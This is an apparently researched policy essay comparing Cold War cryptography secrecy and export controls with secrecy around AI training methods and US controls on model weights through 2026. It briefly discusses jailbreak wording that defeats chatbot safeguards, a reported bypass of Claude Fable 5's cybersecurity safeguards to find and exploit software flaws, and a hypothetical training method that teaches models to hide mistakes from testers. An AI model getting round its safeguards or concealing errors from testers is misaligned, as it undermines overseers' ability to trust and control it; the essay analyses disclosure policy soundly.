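Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford publicly proposed public-key cryptography in June 1976. That November they published Williamson's key exchange, with *q* limited to primes. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT released the method now called RSA, which differs from Cocks's mainly in that the recipient chooses the exponent.

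| Idea | Secret paper | Open paper | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last interval understates Williamson's lead, because he wrote up the idea long after he had it. GCHQ did not disclose any of this until 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepts the claim of parallel invention.

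Secrecy kept the method from other governments for a few years, but Britain seems to have gained little from having it first. In December 1977, eight months after the RSA paper, Ellis wrote in an internal paper that the method was "being considered for possible applications" (quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange).

Diffie and Hellman also had no sign that anyone had solved the problem, unlike the developers who followed OpenAI into reasoning models. Academic cryptography had only a few dozen researchers as late as 1982. AI has far more groups working on similar problems, so a secret of similar importance would probably not last three years.

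### A warning letter and two patent orders

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. It feared that open research would help foreign governments attack American ciphers or lead them to adopt ciphers it could not break. According to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the agency regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified, though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material.

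The NSA first tried to influence research funding. In April 1977 two of its officials suggested to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American academic research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations found no law, policy or regulation to support this claim. The NSA had also reviewed and approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal was so general that the NSA "did not spot the threat".

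In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing or presenting work on cryptography could break arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative. Hellman had earlier asked the agency which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him.

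Stanford's lawyer advised that publication was legal, but recommended that Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig not present their own papers at a symposium that October. They stood on stage while Hellman spoke for them, and the government took no action. Such research was already spreading by then. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August, its inventors received 7,000 requests for their technical report.

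The government had clearer legal authority over patent applications. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Commissioner of Patents must order an applicant to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. Breaking the order can bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The House Committee on Government Operations counted about 4,100 orders in force at the start of 1978 and found that no court had ever reviewed whether one was justified. Inventors can claim compensation, but they had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945.

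Two secrecy orders caused an outcry in 1978. One covered an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, and the other covered an inexpensive voice scrambler that a few engineers in Seattle planned to sell. The government lifted both within months. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who had become head of the NSA in 1977, called the Davida order a "bureaucratic error" because the material was already in the open literature. He had approved the scrambler order himself after his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that doubtful cases should be decided in favour of security.

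Inman also said that no question of secrecy would have arisen if Davida had published in a journal. The Act covers only patent applicants, so an inventor can avoid it by publishing or by keeping a trade secret. If an AI laboratory does not apply to patent its training methods, the Patent Office never reviews them.

Inman wanted legal authority over cryptography similar to that in the Atomic Energy Act, which includes the born-secret rule. But the Carter administration and Congress were loosening Pentagon controls at the time, and the NSA's history describes his bill as "dead on arrival".

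### Voluntary review

Research grants remained a source of pressure. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal, because the NSA wanted to fund that work itself. Adleman refused NSA funding, fearing that the agency would classify his results. The NSF funded him that December, on condition that he let it review potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before publication.

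*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the compromise that followed. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed. It proposed instead that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. An author who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the President's science adviser, and could ignore the result. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one.

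By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. The count excludes papers by researchers who chose not to take part, and the agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Stanford Magazine reports that the scheme ran for about a decade before it "fell apart", in Inman's words, as uses for cryptography multiplied.

Wallerstein gives three reasons why even this modest success might not carry over to other fields. Academic cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year, few of them caused problems, and the reviewing agency was expert in the subject. AI research is much larger, and no American agency has comparable experience of training frontier models.

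### Export controls and the *Bernstein* case

American law treated cryptography with defence uses as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. The rule also covered software, and exporting software was becoming hard to distinguish from publishing it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. Its source code, the version of a program that people write and read, filled less than four printed pages. The State Department told him that he would need a licence to export the code, a plain-English explanation of it, or his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued in February 1995.

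Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest rules that controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. He showed that it was easy to turn a publicly available hash function into a cipher. A rule on AI efficiency techniques could face the same difficulty if someone can build a restricted method from unrestricted parts.

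In 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's arms rules to the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations. Posting source code on the internet without precautions against foreign downloads still counted as export, but publishing the same code in a printed book did not. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. Volunteers in Europe rebuilt the email encryption program PGP from scanned pages of its printed source code.

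Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and found first the old rules and then the new ones unconstitutional. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, objected that the rules required a licence before publication and let officials decide as they wished. Applications referred to the President could also be delayed indefinitely, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher replied that people also write source code for other people to read, and that having some practical function does not remove its protection.

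The dissenting judge, T. G. Nelson, thought that most people want encryption code in order to use it, and very few to read it. That argument would be stronger for model weights, which nobody reads as text.

The government obtained a rehearing before a larger panel, and the court withdrew its earlier opinion. Early in 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its rules on published encryption code, and the court sent the case back to Judge Patel. She dismissed it in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. McCullagh (2003) reports that she did so after the government said it would no longer try to enforce parts of them. In a separate lawsuit by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

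### What survives in law

The disputes of the 1970s also produced a more general policy. A National Academy of Sciences review in 1982 concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken the country's security, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which is still the basic American policy on open research. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, the government should leave such results unrestricted as far as possible and classify them where national security requires control.

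NSDD-189 offers little protection to most frontier AI development, which companies pay for and often keep private, because it expressly distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary work.

The export regulations have a broader exclusion, which covers unclassified technology or software that its owner has published, meaning made available to the public without limits on sharing it. It also covers sending a manuscript to a foreign journal if the author intends to publish it. Explaining an unpublished, controlled technique to a foreign colleague can still require a licence, even inside the United States, because the law treats it as a deemed export. The exclusion also matters for anyone who releases model weights openly.

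American export law already exempts public information, but that exemption is easier to remove than a constitutional right. Reagan's directive applies only as long as presidents keep it, and the 1996 regulations denied the exemption to encryption software while keeping it for most other software. An administration could try the same with AI training code, though it would then face the First Amendment arguments that Bernstein raised.

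### Failure or delay

American policy failed almost immediately to keep cryptographic mathematics secret. Researchers published the central ideas in 1976 and 1977, and the government prosecuted none of them. It withdrew its patent secrecy orders within months, and its review scheme worked only when authors cooperated.

The argument that government controls delayed strong encryption rests on their effect on products. In the 1970s the NSA asked IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, later widely used by banks, from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise made a search 256 times easier than it would have been with IBM's original design. The decision had a wide effect because companies are reluctant to build ciphers that are not in the national standards. Export rules later had a similar influence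 on software. In the 1990s Netscape sold an international version of its web browser with 40-bit encryption, while American customers could get 128-bit encryption.

Some of the delay would have happened even without the controls. Inman told Stanford Magazine that foreign governments and companies adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had feared, because "there was no demand" outside government. The National Research Council's *Policy Options for the Future* (1996) warned that ending export controls would not by itself secure foreign markets for American products, since customers take time to build encryption into existing systems. Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the controls from that of weak demand.

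The delay also did harm at home. Hellman had argued in 1977 that poor commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. Inman came to share his concern after thieves stole parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter. He said that if he were deciding again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available to companies.

Slow demand for encryption is the part of this history least likely to repeat in AI. Few businesses in 1977 wanted to encrypt their messages, but every AI developer wants to train models more cheaply. The controls that plausibly delayed encryption applied to products that companies wanted to sell abroad, but a training technique can spread without a product because a competitor can read about it and use it in private.

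## Laboratories that stopped publishing their methods

Even without government controls, a company that finds a better training method has reasons to hide it. Until about 2019, the leading AI laboratories nevertheless published most of their methods. Google's researchers described the Transformer in an open paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Both companies have since become much more secretive, saying that people might misuse the work or that competitors might copy it. Outsiders often cannot tell which worry mattered more.

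### OpenAI from GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published a paper on the method but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. The company released the larger versions in May, August and November, the last with 1.5 billion parameters.

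During those nine months, OpenAI worked with four outside organisations that were studying the risks, and its staff monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found some people discussing misuse, but these people showed little technical understanding, and nobody seemed to be building anything serious. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the launch. They thought state-sponsored groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, but could not observe them, so their search revealed little about the most capable misusers.

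OpenAI had withheld the weights of the larger GPT-2 models but not the know-how. Two master's students at Brown University trained a similar model and released it, partly to show that anyone could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also reproduced GPT-2 but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concede that motivated people could replicate the larger models once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a small version. To delay replication longer, a company would have had to withhold the description as well.

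OpenAI stopped publishing its methods in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It omits the model's size, detailed architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

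The GPT-4 report does not say whether competition or safety was the stronger reason for withholding details. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that month that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected safety to matter more as models improved. What OpenAI withheld fits his account, since knowing how it assembled its data would greatly help a competing laboratory but would not help someone use GPT-4 to write scam emails. OpenAI had also reviewed its GPT-2 decision every few months, but the GPT-4 report gave no date for disclosing more and said only that OpenAI planned to share technical details with additional outside parties who could advise on how much to disclose.

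### Publication review at Google DeepMind

In spring 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025), which carried the story, cites seven current and former research scientists who described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to share papers that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini model look bad compared with others. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper deserved publication.

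The reported reasons are commercial, and none concerns misuse. One current researcher could not imagine the laboratory publishing the Transformer today. A former researcher said that the company now "cares more about product and less about getting research results out", according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. All these accounts come from unnamed staff. If they are right, Google has learned from publishing the Transformer to keep commercially valuable research to itself.

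A six-month delay is modest, equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 in compute if algorithmic efficiency triples each year and about 3.2 if it rises tenfold. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the head of the European startup still warned that the rules would stifle innovation. The approvals may matter more than the embargo, because an author who expects a long internal argument may never write the paper.

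### What companies disclose in 2026

AI companies rarely publish their rules on publication, so the best evidence is what they release. OpenAI has become fairly open about the pace of its research. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that AI agents there do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. OpenAI's researchers also use models that are months ahead of anything the public can try. Anthropic likewise reports how much faster its staff work with Claude and publishes long safety reports on its models, but it keeps the models' size and training recipes private. Competitors can learn from figures like these that a way of working is productive, but not how to copy it.

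For years, Meta was the exception among the largest American companies because it continued to publish its methods. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3 described the model in enough detail for Barnett to list the innovations behind it. Several of the most detailed recent accounts of large models have come from Chinese laboratories, especially DeepSeek.

### How long a secret lasts

Reasoning models offer the clearest test, because DeepSeek published a working method only about four months after OpenAI demonstrated o1. OpenAI must have had its method for some time before that, so it had exclusive use for longer than four months. But a company earns money by selling models whose abilities anyone can test, so it can't delay demonstrating them for long without losing income.

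By comparison, DeepSeek published its latent attention method openly, and about nine months still passed before other groups published papers on adding it to existing models. The two cases differ too much to establish a rule, partly because other groups had much more to gain from reasoning. Still, they suggest that withholding a paper achieves little once a product has shown the result.

Outsiders also guess at unpublished methods. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), which came out in the same month as GPT-4, criticizes OpenAI's report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the model's architecture. It calculates that a dense model of the size under discussion would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3. It therefore speculates that GPT-4 works more like a mixture-of-experts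 model, a design Google had already published. OpenAI did not confirm this. Even with a correct guess, other laboratories would have known only which general design to pursue, and would have had to work out the details by experiment.

All these examples are secrets that outsiders learned of or suspected. Outsiders cannot count the secrets that no one has rediscovered, so four months probably understates how long a secret typically lasts. Methods that work only on very large clusters should stay secret longer. A laboratory's record of failed experiments may stay secret longer still, because competitors can tell from a product that something worked but not what was tried and failed.

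### Theft, staff moves and the courts

Companies rely mainly on trade-secret law to protect their methods. Schliep (2026), in *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, reports lawyers' view that such lawsuits have become popular because competition for engineers is fierce and other intellectual property protection for AI is weak. In the United States, however, it is legal to discover a trade secret independently or by taking apart a product, so OpenAI could not have sued DeepSeek merely for working out how to train a reasoning model.

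The owner must also have made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed a woman's claim that OpenAI had used AI "frameworks" she had developed while using its public chatbot. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* explains that she had shared her ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. An engineer who pastes unpublished training code into a personal chatbot account could undermine an employer's claim in the same way.

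The best-documented theft is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Over roughly the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

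A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, after most of the copying.

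The theft counts stood, and each carried up to ten years in prison, whereas the maximum for passing on nuclear Restricted Data is life. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day. This was above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. The next month the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

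Ding was sentenced about three years and four months after his last upload. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the best methods had become nearly 40 times as efficient by then. Prosecution may deter other employees, but it can't recover information that has already leaked. Ding's files also show that some know-how depends on chips, since software for coordinating thousands of processors is most useful to someone who has them. Chip controls therefore still have some effect after a theft.

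Proving that a competitor gained from an employee's move is harder still. Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later. The judge dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that she dismissed it for good in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take xAI's secrets. The ruling did not settle what Li himself took.

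Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026 in a trade-secrets case about consumer hardware (Law360, *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). In October, OpenAI alleged that one of its own employees had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased product to personal accounts before joining Apple. Apple says it has found no evidence of this (ABC Money, *OpenAI vs Apple lawsuit*, 2026). Both disputes concern products, not training methods.

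Lawsuits work best when someone has copied files. An engineer who changes jobs also remembers what worked, and a court can't easily establish how much of that knowledge belongs to the old employer. California, home to many of the big American laboratories, doesn't enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

### Guarding know-how inside a company

Ding's conduct suggests which precautions matter. Over about a year, he moved files to a personal account. Mint reports that he had an intern use his Google ID card while he was in China promoting his company, to make it look as if he was at the office. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. A company can block transfers to personal accounts, flag bulk copying, compare badge records with other signs of where staff are, and review what departing staff have opened. It can also restrict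 each team to the code and results it needs, and vet the few people who see everything.

These measures protect documents better than ideas. A limit on outgoing data can slow a thief copying a terabyte of weights, but a researcher can pass on a one-sentence finding in conversation. Dividing up access reduces this risk, but engineers who can't see one another's failed experiments will repeat some of them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still lists strong security for algorithmic secrets, and how governments could promote it, among its open research questions.

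### What secrecy costs open science

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about topics such as data, compute and the use of their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed its questions and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. Even so, developers in that edition were especially secretive about training data and training compute, both of which OpenAI also withheld in 2023.

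Results are hard to reproduce when laboratories don't publish their methods. If a university group finds that GPT-4 does badly on some kind of question, it can't tell whether the cause is the data, the architecture or the later training, because OpenAI has published none of them. The group can study open-weight models instead, but those aren't the systems most people use.

Expertise has also moved into the companies. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Those trends began well before the laboratories stopped publishing their methods, and the cost of compute probably explains much of them, so secrecy can't be the main cause. But secrecy does make the consequences worse. A professor who joined Google in 2015 usually kept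 publishing, so the public kept much of the benefit of their work.

Frazier describes friends and colleagues leaving academic posts at prestigious institutions such as Stanford for the companies he and Chandar call the "Silicon Tower". The two worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what these companies build. Restrictions on know-how would make this worse if only employees of the regulated companies understood the controlled methods.

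Secrecy also makes it harder for outside safety researchers to see what a laboratory is working on, and so to hold it to account. A rule that discourages papers unfavourable to a company's product removes some of the most useful evidence about that product. The size of this loss is unknown because unsubmitted papers are hard to count.

### When publishing helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give a method for judging whether a publication helps people who would misuse a technology more than people who would guard against misuse. They wrote in response to the GPT-2 debate, in which both sides had borrowed ideas from computer security. Security researchers usually report a software flaw to the vendor before telling the public, and the vendor can often send out a complete fix within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is different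 because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software update can't change people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

Two questions determine how much a publication helps attackers:

- **Counterfactual possession:** would they get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or from one another?
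- **Absorption and application:** can they understand it, and does it contain everything they need?

The same questions apply to defenders, and their gain also depends on how many more people will work on a defence after publication, whether an effective defence exists, and what it costs to distribute.

A publication most benefits people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what a laboratory releases. A scientific insight mostly helps groups that had nearly found it, code helps less skilled people, and weights help anyone who can't afford the training run.

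Researchers often argue that they may as well publish because somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe set this argument aside and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible for a community that can agree on norms, since otherwise every researcher could use the others as an excuse to publish. It is much less useful to a single company or country, whose restraint binds nobody else, because what it can achieve by withholding depends largely on how soon others will publish.

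The framework leads to quite different conclusions about an efficiency method and a safety finding. The table shows it applied to a method that halves training compute and to a prompt that makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards.

| Question | Method that halves training compute | Words that defeat safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Would misusers find it anyway? | Large states probably, criminals rarely | Often, by trial and error |
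| Can they use it? | Only with chips and engineers | Yes, at once |
| Does it help to build a defence? | Hardly | Yes, if the developer learns of it |
| Can the defence spread? | There is no specific defence to spread | Quickly for a hosted model, hardly at all for downloaded copies |

The efficiency method does badly on this test. Knowing how to train more cheaply does not help anyone resist misuse, just as, in Shevlane and Dafoe's example, a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. Regulators do need to know when a compute threshold has become too high, but a laboratory could tell them the size of the efficiency gain without disclosing the method.

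The harm from publishing may still be small. Criminals with little money can download an open-weight model instead of training one, so the Goldilocks zone consists mainly of states and companies with a fair number of chips and weaker research teams. Halving the compute they need moves them forward by only some months. The framework also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, so even if a paper on efficiency slightly helps misusers, the framework alone can't establish that the author should withhold it.

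Whether to publish wording that bypasses a model's safeguards depends on where the model runs. If the developer hosts it, the finder should treat the wording like a software flaw, telling the developer first and publishing after the fix. A developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with master keys. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Publishing does limited extra harm for open-weight models, though, because anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards by further training.

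Other safety findings are easier to judge. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes from testers. Publishing this would give almost nothing to people who want to misuse models, but it would let every developer who uses the method change it, including many who might not have noticed the problem on their own. The framework therefore strongly favours publishing. Yet a company might hold back such a paper because it makes its model look bad, as the former DeepMind researchers described. Reviewers who look for competitive value will tend to stop papers on efficiency, which the security test would also hold back, but they may stop the safety findings that defenders most need as well.

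## US controls on model weights, 2025 to 2026

Weights are easier to guard than methods because they sit in one large file that few people need to copy. They are also more useful to a thief, who can run a copied model at once on a few chips but would still have to pay for a training run after stealing a method. Nobody can get the file back once it has been copied. The United States has tried to control finished models in two ways, first with a worldwide rule that it never enforced and then with a private letter to one company. The company took two models offline the same day.

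### Classification 4E091

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with AI chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights by adding a new code, 4E091, to the list of controlled items.

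Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that 4E091 covered models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code, so it mostly left training methods alone. BIS did not think any existing model had reached the threshold but expected the most advanced ones to reach it soon. The rule exempted:

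- any model whose weights the developer had published
- closed models that a developer had made from published ones, if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher
- closed models that took less training compute than the largest published model.

The last exemption made the control depend on which models open developers published. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, every closed model trained with less compute would have become free to export, even a much more capable one, because the rule measured models only by their training compute. A Chinese company could have loosened American controls by publishing a large but mediocre model. The threshold would also not have covered later models that reached the same ability with less compute.

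Exporters of covered weights would have needed a licence for every destination, and officials would have presumed against granting one outside a short list of low-risk countries. A company from a listed country could keep weights in most other places without a licence if the facility met security guidelines, according to the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced abroad on chips subject to American export law. A French laboratory that trained a closed model of this size on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to a Brazilian company. BIS warned cloud providers that they could share responsibility if they helped a customer outside the listed countries train such a model and the customer then exported it without a licence.

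The department justified the rule on security grounds. In its press release, it cited the danger of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and human rights abuses, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would keep the most advanced AI away from foreign adversaries while letting partner countries share the benefits.

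Industry groups objected at once. Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, said that officials had rushed a complex rule and that it could fragment supply chains and discourage people from using American technology. Nvidia's Ned Finkle said it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming PCs. Both objections were about hardware. The control on weights covered no existing model, so it gave companies much less to object to. Some AI companies, including Anthropic, publicly supported the rule.

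The Trump administration abandoned the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, officials said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Days earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate committee that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed the right general approach, though he added that some guardrails should remain (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025).

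However, the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. One version of the Commerce Department's press release had announced a rescission, while the other announced only that the department had initiated one. Officials told GAO that they had only begun the process. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that the department's decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that should have been submitted to Congress for review.

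BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, some companies may technically have needed a licence to store their models abroad in the preceding 18 months, although the Commerce Department had promised not to ask for one.

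### The order of 12 June 2026

The second attempt began three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models. Fable 5 had safeguards that limited its use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around these safeguards. The method reportedly let users get the model to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

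ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* identifies the caller as Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. He phoned the administration on Thursday 11 June. At 5:21 the next afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before the company could give any foreign national access to either model, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Anthropic's statement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department backed the order with a threat of prosecution.

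Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, and kept its older models running. According to Mondaq, the company called the safeguard problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, 2026, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*).

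The reason in Lutnick's letter differed from the reported trigger. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A ban on foreign users is a sensible response to that risk, but it does much less about a flaw in the safeguards, which an American criminal could exploit just as easily. The department may have chosen the reason that best fitted its legal powers.

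The government eased the order in two steps. Anthropic's senior technical staff met officials in Washington on 15 June, and by 26 June the company had agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The exemption letter did not mention Fable 5.

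On 30 June a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after it began (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Lutnick said BIS had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. In late July Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions, although licence rules no longer required this (National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*).

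### Is-informed letters and deemed exports

Most export rules apply to everyone who deals in a listed item. The regulations also let BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, because the duty starts when the bureau informs the company. BIS can send one without a public comment period or a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In June 2026 this let the department act within a day of hearing about the problem.

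Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also allow the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence user. Both provisions had existed for years, but according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, the department had never treated an AI model as a whole, or access to one, as an export.

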